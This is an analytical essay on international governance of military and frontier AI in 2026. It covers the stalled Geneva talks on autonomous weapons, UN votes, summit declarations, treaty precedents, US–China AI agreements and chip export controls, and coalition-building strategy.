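Before the November conference, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian, reported that these seven wanted a treaty within a year. The most detailed account of what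 followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He describes a main proposal with a 2028 deadline, which a clear majority backed early in the week, and a version with a one-year deadline, which had about a dozen supporters.

Russia stalled the conference on its first morning by blocking the agenda. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia had used the same objection in November 2024 to force the convention's annual meeting into an informal format, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. In 2026 the delegates again did most of their bargaining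 informally and behind closed doors.

Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

- By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the sign for disputed text. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
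- During the night, this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
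- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to A News, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. The parties would also have to accept that recommendation by consensus.

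The majority gave up so much to one delegation because the expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of the year, and without a new text the talks would have lapsed. That would have hurt the states that wanted rules far more than it hurt Russia, so the majority kept accepting emptier drafts rather than end up with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that delegates could not leave with empty hands, according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a copy of an AFP report on the aggregator Head Topics.

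Accounts differ on the role the United States played. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible, saying that both chipped away at the text and got what they had sought. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times made the same accusation, and Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. But diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary. An unnamed diplomat told AFP on the last night that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations.

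These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. The United States opposed a binding treaty throughout, though it pointed to that week's talks between Trump and Xi on human control. By Saturday morning the draft no longer promised a treaty, and the objections Løvold reports from those last hours came from Russia. Washington may have been willing to accept "negotiate" by then, but nobody found out because Russia was certain to refuse.

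When one state is sure to object, others can also hide their own reluctance. Meyer said that nobody was innocent and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. According to a United Nations (2025) working paper, France and Germany were among 44 governments that supported a joint statement of readiness to negotiate in November 2025, but according to The Guardian both preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva. China abstained when a UN committee voted on autonomous weapons in October 2026 and a month later was among those supporting or open to a protocol. A state risks little by showing such openness when another state is going to block the text. Counts of supporters (around 100 states, according to Reuters) may therefore overstate how many would have signed.

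The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement. So did Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and she insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. They have a point about the mandate's object, which has gone from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument" in five years. The verb may also matter less than the night's argument suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's own proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty.

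But that committee could fall back on a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, which gave a lone objector a reason to compromise. The Geneva group has no such fallback. It has also lost the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, so an objector can dispute the content of the instrument as well as its legal force. According to the Guardian, the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. That leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, which did not ban or restrict any type of weapon.

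### Majority votes in the General Assembly

The Arms Trade Treaty shows what changing the voting rule can do, because the text stayed the same. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The vote ended the three states' veto over the text but did not bind them, since a treaty binds only the states that join it.

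The Assembly often adopts resolutions without a vote, and diplomats call this consensus too. It is weaker than the Geneva version because a state that objects can ask for a vote but loses if the majority is against it.

| Date | What the resolution was for | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 |
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy civilian AI (American draft) | No vote |
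| July 2024 | Capacity-building (Chinese draft) | No vote |
| December 2024 | Informal consultations on autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote |
| December 2025 | Further exchanges on military AI | 167–5 |
| December 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 |
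| October 2026 | Negotiations on autonomous weapons (committee stage) | 163–5–9 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on civilian AI (committee stage) | 79–57–42 |

The votes on autonomous weapons are the easiest to compare. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the sponsors could have passed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that year, but left it out because a few states, above all the United States, strongly opposed it. A large military power therefore softened the text without having a veto. The sponsors wanted its goodwill, probably because a treaty without the United States would cover less. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the final text.

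In October 2026, the sponsors added a call for negotiations to the text. Support barely fell, with 163 states in favour compared with 166 two years before. The opponents were now Belarus, North Korea, Russia, Israel and the United States. A month later, most of those 163 governments met in Geneva under the other rule and could not get the word "negotiate" into a mandate.

A lopsided vote can also mean that the text requires little of governments. The 2023 resolution committed them only to reading a report. The closest result in the table, 79 to 57 on the Russian draft, is harder to interpret because governments may have been judging the sponsor as much as the content.

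Assembly resolutions are recommendations to states, but within the UN the Assembly can give orders. It can create a body, pay for it and choose its members. The clearest example is the vote on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All member states allowed the August 2025 resolution to pass after negotiators confined both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI and made the Panel's reports non-prescriptive, meaning that its scientists do not tell governments what to do. Six months later, the United States objected to the Panel as UN overreach, forced a vote on the 40 appointments and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay's support. Under the Geneva rule, its objection would have left the Panel without members.

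The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave objectors little to block. Its founding resolution provided for the co-chairs to summarise the discussions, so governments did not have to agree on a common text at the first session, in July 2026. They exchanged views and heard the Panel's findings, but made no commitments. The mixed verdicts of the Brookings participants are consistent with a meeting where every state could speak freely because nothing said there would be binding.

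### Declarations that only the willing sign

The AI summits have used opt-in texts from the start. A state that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without stopping the others, and signing is a political promise that no court can enforce.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | How the text treats risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
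| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Severe risks, and work on thresholds for identifying them |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | United States and United Kingdom | Safety as one aim among several, beside openness, inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No major AI power | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, with voluntary measures by industry |

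From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the language about danger became much milder. This matches the five-state example, in which drafters gain signatures by asking for less. But other things changed between the summits. Britain called the first summit specifically to discuss safety, whereas France and India wanted to discuss investment and development. The United States also had a new administration from January 2025. Four texts are too few to separate these causes.

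The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. No single edit would have satisfied both governments. The French hosts published the statement anyway. Under a consensus rule, they would have had no statement, or a shorter one.

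An absent power can still influence an opt-in text if the host badly wants its signature. India got the United States and Britain to sign a year after both had refused. Its declaration contained no concrete obligations, which was probably part of the reason, though India's different agenda may have mattered as much.

Important states may also decline to endorse even a mild text. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. About 60, including the United States, had endorsed the equivalent text in 2024. According to BTW Media, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments like the principles but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries do not follow them. An opt-in text does not remove that fear, because it gives signatories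 no assurance about what other states will do.

### Leaving the forum

When one state blocks stronger rules, the states that want them can negotiate in another forum. Campaigners have suggested this for autonomous weapons since at least 2021, and two treaties provide precedents.

In 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on antipersonnel landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protect South Korea. The others refused, the United States stayed out, and 122 states signed in December.

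Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. After the weapons convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, Norway gathered the states that wanted a ban, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. In this case the absent powers did affect the wording, because several American allies insisted on an article that lets members fight alongside states that still use the weapons.

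When some states leave to write a treaty elsewhere, the most important states may not follow. The United States, Russia, China and India all had large stocks of the weapons, and they joined neither treaty. Brazil, which made cluster munitions and stayed out of that treaty, is now among the seven states asking for binding rules on autonomous weapons. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021) reports that diplomats in Geneva argued that year that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if the countries that signed it didn't make them.

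How much this matters depends on the holdout's share of the activity. Suppose that in the five-state example the most reluctant state does 40% of the world's AI training and the others do 15% each. A consensus limit of 0.1 covers all five states, so strictness multiplied by coverage is 0.10. An opt-in limit of 0.6 covers only the three willing states, which do 45% of training, so the product is 0.27 and leaving achieves more. If the reluctant state does 90% and the others 2.5% each, the opt-in product falls to 0.045, and the weak consensus text achieves more.

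With a share of 75%, about the American share of computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the two figures are nearly equal (0.11 and 0.10). The strictness values are invented, so the near-tie means nothing in itself. The measure also overstates what the opt-in text achieves, because it treats every unit of training as equally dangerous. If most of the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, a treaty that leaves out that developer's country achieves much less than its calculated figure.

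Supporters of such treaties reply that a ban can change the conduct of states that never join it, by making the weapon disreputable and hard to sell. Some evidence supports this. The United States has used no antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, apart from a single one in Afghanistan in 2002. The last American maker of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, saying the political climate made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales.

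Neither case isolates the effect of a treaty. American restraint on mines began before the landmine treaty existed, and Textron's decision came after an outcry over Saudi Arabia's use of cluster munitions in Yemen. The treaties may have strengthened a change in opinion that had already started and had helped produce them.

The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of that restraint. Russia has used both cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines widely. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Allies such as Britain and Canada restated their opposition to cluster munitions but did not prevent the transfer. Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), a paper for the cluster treaty's 2026 review conference, credits the treaty with a stronger global norm but also lists slower accession, continued use, transfer and production by outsiders, and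 the withdrawal of one member, Lithuania. Lithuania has since left the landmine treaty too, as have Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland. All five border Russia, and in these cases states outside the treaties changed the conduct of members.

The reply is weaker still for frontier AI. Mines and cluster munitions have visible victims, and most armies could manage without them. A frontier model is valuable to its owner in peace and war, and an outsider can train one without hurting anyone. But a treaty among the willing would have more power over AI than over mines in one respect, because American and Chinese developers want to sell to customers in many countries. Members could keep a model out of their markets until it passed their tests, as the European Union can already do under its own law. That would give an outside developer a commercial reason to comply, though only for the models it wanted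 to sell in member countries.

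## What the United States and China settle between themselves

Canada and Norway took dozens of states with them when they left a stalled forum. The United States and China have also worked outside the large forums, but only with each other. Their presidents discussed the control of AI at four meetings between 2024 and 2026, and some results are much firmer than others.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in speech | In operation by early December 2026 |
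|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | Nothing; the text is a principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | No signed text on AI | Discussion of guardrails | Nothing on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | An AI incident channel, and a dialogue to meet by November | Xi's call for safeguards, which Trump resisted | Channel reported as not yet working in mid-November |
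| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Chinese summary: AI should always stay under human control | American accounts of a shared view on military AI and of future "joint guardrails" | No known mechanism |

### From Lima to Shenzhen

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, each government published a summary committing to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The commitment covers only the final decision, not how far software may go in detecting an attack or recommending a response, which could matter as much to a president with minutes to decide. It also gives neither side a way to check that the other is complying.

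Trump and Xi talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), written before their next meeting.

The talks moved faster in September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not answer immediately. Six days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the alert channel. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

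The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). China's summary of the next summit still used "artificial intelligence".

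By mid-November the channel was not working. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Sources conflict on whether the dialogue had begun. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. A Bloomberg report of 17 November, carried by The Straits Times as *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, still described the first one as upcoming. The two reports may refer to different meetings. Neither was strictly the first, because the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint text.

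A delay of two months is not unusual between these governments. They agreed on a Board of Trade after the May summit, and the White House said in September that it had begun operating. China's Commerce Ministry dates the board's first meeting to 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times. Trade officials can rely on established terms such as "tariff", but the officials building the AI channel must first decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

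Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both CNBC quotations come from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

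The wide version of the commitment would bar a drone from choosing a target without a person taking part, while the narrow one would let a general approve an offensive and leave every strike in it to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks which version the American government means, and the government has not explained.

No written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement, VOA reported, so Washington would have no agreed wording to cite if a Chinese commander later let software run an attack. According to the Chinese summary, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does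 not confirm it, because it does not mention armed forces and records only what Xi urged, not what the two men agreed.

On 20 November Trump also told reporters, "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." He did not say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (NPR/KJZZ, 2026). Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Another trade quarrel was in the news in early December. Sky News Arabia reported that the two presidents were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

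### What two parties make easier

The United States and China jointly announced the incident channel six days after the United States proposed it. It helped that a promise to telephone commits them to little, and that no third delegation could block the agenda or demand a change of verb, as Russia did at the Geneva weapons conference two months later.

Two governments can also keep a secret more easily than many can. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy publicly promised only not to invade Cuba, but he privately promised to take American missiles out of Turkey as well. Turkey and the other NATO allies would probably have objected had they been part of the negotiations, and Kennedy did not want to seem to be trading away their defence. Secrecy is similarly useful in AI, because warning of a runaway model reveals a weakness, and a government will admit that to one rival more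 readily than to 192 other states. But outsiders cannot distinguish a confidential arrangement from an empty one, and they do not know which the Shenzhen understanding is.

Trades across issues are also simpler between two countries. Suppose a safety rule would leave the United States 4 better off and China 2 worse off, while a sale of chips would leave China 5 better off and the United States 1 worse off. China would reject a deal on the rule alone, and the United States would reject a deal on the sale alone, but a deal on both would leave each country 3 better off. A third state might gain nothing from the rule or the sale, and would want something for itself before it agreed.

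Washington and Beijing already have a deal of this kind, though not over safety. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. By November, American officials were complaining that shipments of Chinese rare-earth magnets were too slow and too small.

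With only two parties, it is also easier to tell who broke a promise. If a Chinese model causes serious harm in the United States and nobody in Beijing calls, Washington knows which government failed to call. It can respond by withholding its own warnings, which punishes only the state that broke the promise. In a group of 50, withholding warnings from one member may mean withholding them from all. Even between two states, though, it may be unclear who caused the incident. The attacker may have been a criminal in a third country running a copied model, and each government may honestly believe that the other should have known.

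### The chip rule as a test

A quarrel over one part of a linked deal can end the rest. In the example above, if Washington withdraws the chips after both sides have signed, the safety rule still leaves China worse off by 2, with nothing in return. China then has good reason to drop the rule, even if it has no complaint about safety.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips abroad. Overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China will need American licences. Those already supplying it have 90 days to comply after the rule takes effect. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies operating there, according to Outlook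 India's *US-China AI Chip War*.

The restriction could hurt China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset the Chinese "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan".

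China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

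A quarrel over chips does not seem to be enough to stop talks on safety. That week, Xi still received Trump on schedule and asked for more communication on AI risks, and Bessent came home presenting the military understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. Reuters had reported the delay in the incident channel before the rule came out, so the delay is not evidence that the rule did damage.

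One explanation is that the two governments had never tied the channel to chips. The channel benefits both sides on its own, so China could not complain that the United States had broken its side of a bargain. The safety talks and the chip rule stayed separate even though Bessent led the American side in the talks and, according to the Commerce Department, his Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule.

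Xi had other reasons to keep the appointment. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and the trade truce with the United States was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Cancelling would have put the truce at risk to protest a rule whose full effects were still months away. The safety talks required so little of China that walking out of them would have been a weak threat.

China has at other times stopped talks that were useful to both sides because of a dispute about something else. In August 2022 it cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to the island. A government can put pressure on the other side by suspending talks that the other side values. Keeping chips out of the text removes one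 reason to leave, but it does not prevent a government from suspending talks over another dispute.

The November case shows that the talks can continue after one serious quarrel over chips, at least in the short run. The rule gives existing data centres until at least mid-February to obtain licences, and China may still retaliate. In the early December quarrel, also over export controls, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned companies that they could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations for obeying American controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia.

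### What a pair cannot settle

The chip rule was aimed at China, but most of its text concerns other countries. Chinese developers can rent computing power in Malaysia or Thailand, and Washington cannot stop them without controlling what companies there do. A US–China cap on training would have the same problem, because both governments could enforce it at home while their companies trained larger models abroad, or while developers in third countries trained models without any cap.

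The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest warning that a deal between two powers can depend on a third country. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, with each side's inspectors watching the other. Moscow had insisted that the American warheads for West Germany's 72 Pershing 1a missiles must go too, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had carried out their own cuts.

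In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of other breaches, including placing launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no outside body could rule on the charges. In January 2019 Russia displayed the disputed missile and gave its range as 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. NATO's members sided with the United States, which left the treaty that August. Because the dispute had only two parties, it was clear whom each side was accusing, but they still had no way to settle who was right.

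China, which was not a party to the INF Treaty, had meanwhile built the kinds of missiles that the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. Trump mentioned both China and Russia when he announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw. Washington's formal case was that a Russian missile violated the treaty, and the treaty might have survived if Russia had given that missile up. But the treaty had fewer defenders in Washington when the United States accused Russia, because it limited American missiles in Asia but not Chinese ones.

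In October 2007 the United States and Russia tried to widen the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by issuing a joint statement at the UN that called on other countries to renounce the missiles it banned. None joined. China in particular had little reason to, since joining would have meant giving up most of its missile force, and the two states it worried about most were already bound by the treaty.

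Frontier AI resembles this case in some ways. A limit that the United States and China both observed would cover most of today's frontier development, but the more they held back, the more a developer elsewhere could gain by carrying on. One difference is that China could build missiles with its own industry, whereas a country seeking to become an AI power needs advanced chips, and the United States and its partners control most of the chip supply. The United States and China could use that supply to restrain other states for some years, though they would be enforcing a limit on states that had no part in writing it.

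Adding even one more nuclear power, Russia, to the talks produced little in November. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time that week and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to the NPR report. All three had an interest in avoiding a nuclear accident, but Russia had not joined the 2024 commitment on human control.

### Whether the great powers should go first

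Some argue that the United States and China should write the first rules and then bring in everyone else, a view the AI100 panel's findings support. Others fear that rules written by two governments will serve those two, and that states that didn't help write them will refuse to sign. Both sides can cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

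The drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and each put forward its own draft in 1965. The two countries differed mainly over whether NATO might give West Germany a share in the control of nuclear weapons. The full committee could hardly have settled that question for them, and they reached an understanding in private talks in late 1966. On 24 August 1967 they presented separate but identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank.

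The idea of a treaty, however, was older than the drafts. Ireland, a small state, had pressed for one since 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. In 1965 the Assembly laid down principles for the treaty, including a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers were the first to agree on a text, but by then other states had already set out roughly what they wanted.

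The other governments then changed it. The revised drafts of January 1968 included:

- a new article obliging all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith
- stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology
- a first term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide on an extension, in place of unlimited duration.

The Assembly approved the final version in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 states signed on the first day. Membership has since grown to 191, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal other members dispute. This counts against the claim that states reject rules drafted by two great powers, since most states accepted a treaty that let five countries keep nuclear weapons and banned them for everyone else.

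The states that did object were important. India called the treaty discriminatory. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three built nuclear weapons. France abstained in the UN General Assembly, and China, which then had no seat at the UN, denounced the treaty. Neither joined until 1992. The complaint about exclusion therefore fits the behaviour of the most capable outsiders fairly well, but not that of ordinary states. Those capable outsiders matter most for frontier AI, because a few of them could undo the limits.

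Other US–Soviet drafts fared similarly. The two governments presented joint or identical texts on nuclear weapons on the seabed (1969), biological weapons (1971), the military use of weather modification (1975) and radiological weapons (1979). The first three became treaties, but the Geneva negotiators never adopted the fourth. That is a good success rate for drafts that began with two states, but the superpowers were giving up weapons for which they saw, or claimed to see, little use. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. A limit on frontier AI would restrict something that both great powers want, as the non-proliferation treaty did for India.

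On AI, events have so far happened in the reverse of the order the first view recommends. All UN members created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and the two leading powers agreed on their incident channel 13 months later. Their oldest commitment, made in Lima, has not spread to other countries either. In December 2025, a year after Lima, the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. It may have objected because the resolution covered more than the final decision to use a weapon, but the vote shows that a government can accept a principle with one rival and still oppose a broader version in the Assembly. Trump has also publicly rejected global rules, partly as a message to voters at home, which makes the United States less likely for now to try to widen a deal with China.

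If Washington and Beijing wrote a limit for other states to join, they would probably have to offer something in return, as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. For AI, the nearest equivalents are chips, access to models and help with computing infrastructure, which many poorer states already request at the UN. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States made advanced chips harder to obtain in five of the countries whose data centres such a limit would have to cover.

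## How states form coalitions and in what order they join

Most governments take no part in the talks between the United States and China, but they can gain influence by forming a coalition, a group of states that negotiate, sign agreements or act together. By December 2026, a government could choose among AI coalitions led by the United States, China or France, and several governments had joined more than one.

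### What coalitions do in a large negotiation

Coalitions reduce the number of positions that negotiators have to reconcile. If each of the UN's 193 members had to settle its differences with every other member, they would need 18,528 separate conversations. If they formed five coalitions and each agreed on a common position, the coalitions would need only ten conversations with one another. Coalitions also give small states more weight, because a minister who speaks for 40 governments is harder to ignore than one who speaks for a single small state. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has 134 members, enough to win a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly if they all voted together.

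The talks on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, show that coalitions can both block an agreement and help produce one. As with frontier AI, a few countries made a new technology and many others worried about receiving it. More than 130 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Six grain exporters (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States) had formed the Miami Group. They rejected the rules most others wanted for shipments of modified crops, and the talks collapsed.

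At later meetings the chairman, Juan Mayr, had five coalitions negotiate through spokespeople at a single table. One, the Compromise Group, included Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. Governments adopted the protocol in January 2000, with lighter rules for bulk shipments of crops than for seeds.

Uruguay probably could not have held up 130 governments alone, but it could as part of a coalition of six. A coalition's shared position is also hard to change, because its spokesperson has to take any new offer back to the members, and the least flexible of them may refuse it. Two such blocs can prevent agreement in a consensus forum even when most of their members would accept a compromise.

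### Whom to approach first

Someone building a coalition has to decide whom to ask first. In *Sequencing to Build Coalitions*, James Sebenius (1996), a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, advises working backwards from the party whose agreement is hardest to get and most necessary. The organiser asks whose earlier agreement would do most to persuade that party, then who could persuade that second party, and so on back to someone they can approach today. To do this, the organiser needs to know who defers to whom.

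The Gulf War of 1991 is a standard example. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush wanted Congress to approve the use of force, but many members were sceptical. He went first to the UN Security Council, which authorised force in November 1990. Senators who voted no in January were therefore also opposing a position that the Security Council had endorsed. The Senate approved force by only 52 to 47, a margin small enough that the order may have decided the vote, though this can't be tested. If Bush had asked Congress first and lost, he would have found it much harder to win over other governments.

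Each signature can change the next state's choice. Suppose five states are considering an agreement to report AI incidents. State A will join whatever the others do, B will join if one other state has, C if two have, D if three have and E if four have. A signs, B follows, and eventually all five are members. But suppose an opponent of the agreement offers B a trade concession, and B decides to wait until two others have joined. A signs and nobody follows, although only B has changed its position. The organiser can still bring in all five by getting A, B and C to sign on the same day, since B and C then each have two partners, and D and E will follow.

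The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) started with a joint signing of this kind. China proposed it in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then 29 states, including China, signed together in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early November the total was 38, Xinhua reported.

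The United States built Pax Silica, its supply-chain coalition, in stages. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch in December 2025 but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. KBS lists Britain among the original signatories, but VOA lists only the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, together with the EU, Germany and Greece, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Dutch may have waited for other Europeans before joining a group that many saw as aimed at China, though the timing alone does not prove it.

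Opponents can break a chain by changing the choice of one important member. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, apparently hoping that Israel would strike back and Arab governments would then leave the coalition. The United States sent Israel air defences and persuaded it not to retaliate. A softer method is to invite a member to join a rival group. In October 2026 China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a Brussels news report relayed by Zerkalo.az, although the Commission had already signed up to Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU. Even a rejected invitation may help Beijing if it makes some EU member states ask why they belong only to the American group.

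The leader of a coalition can also discourage other states from joining. Singapore signed a new Pax Silica declaration on 15 November, and the next day Washington issued the chip rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore. A government thinking of joining could reasonably conclude that membership does not guarantee access to advanced chips.

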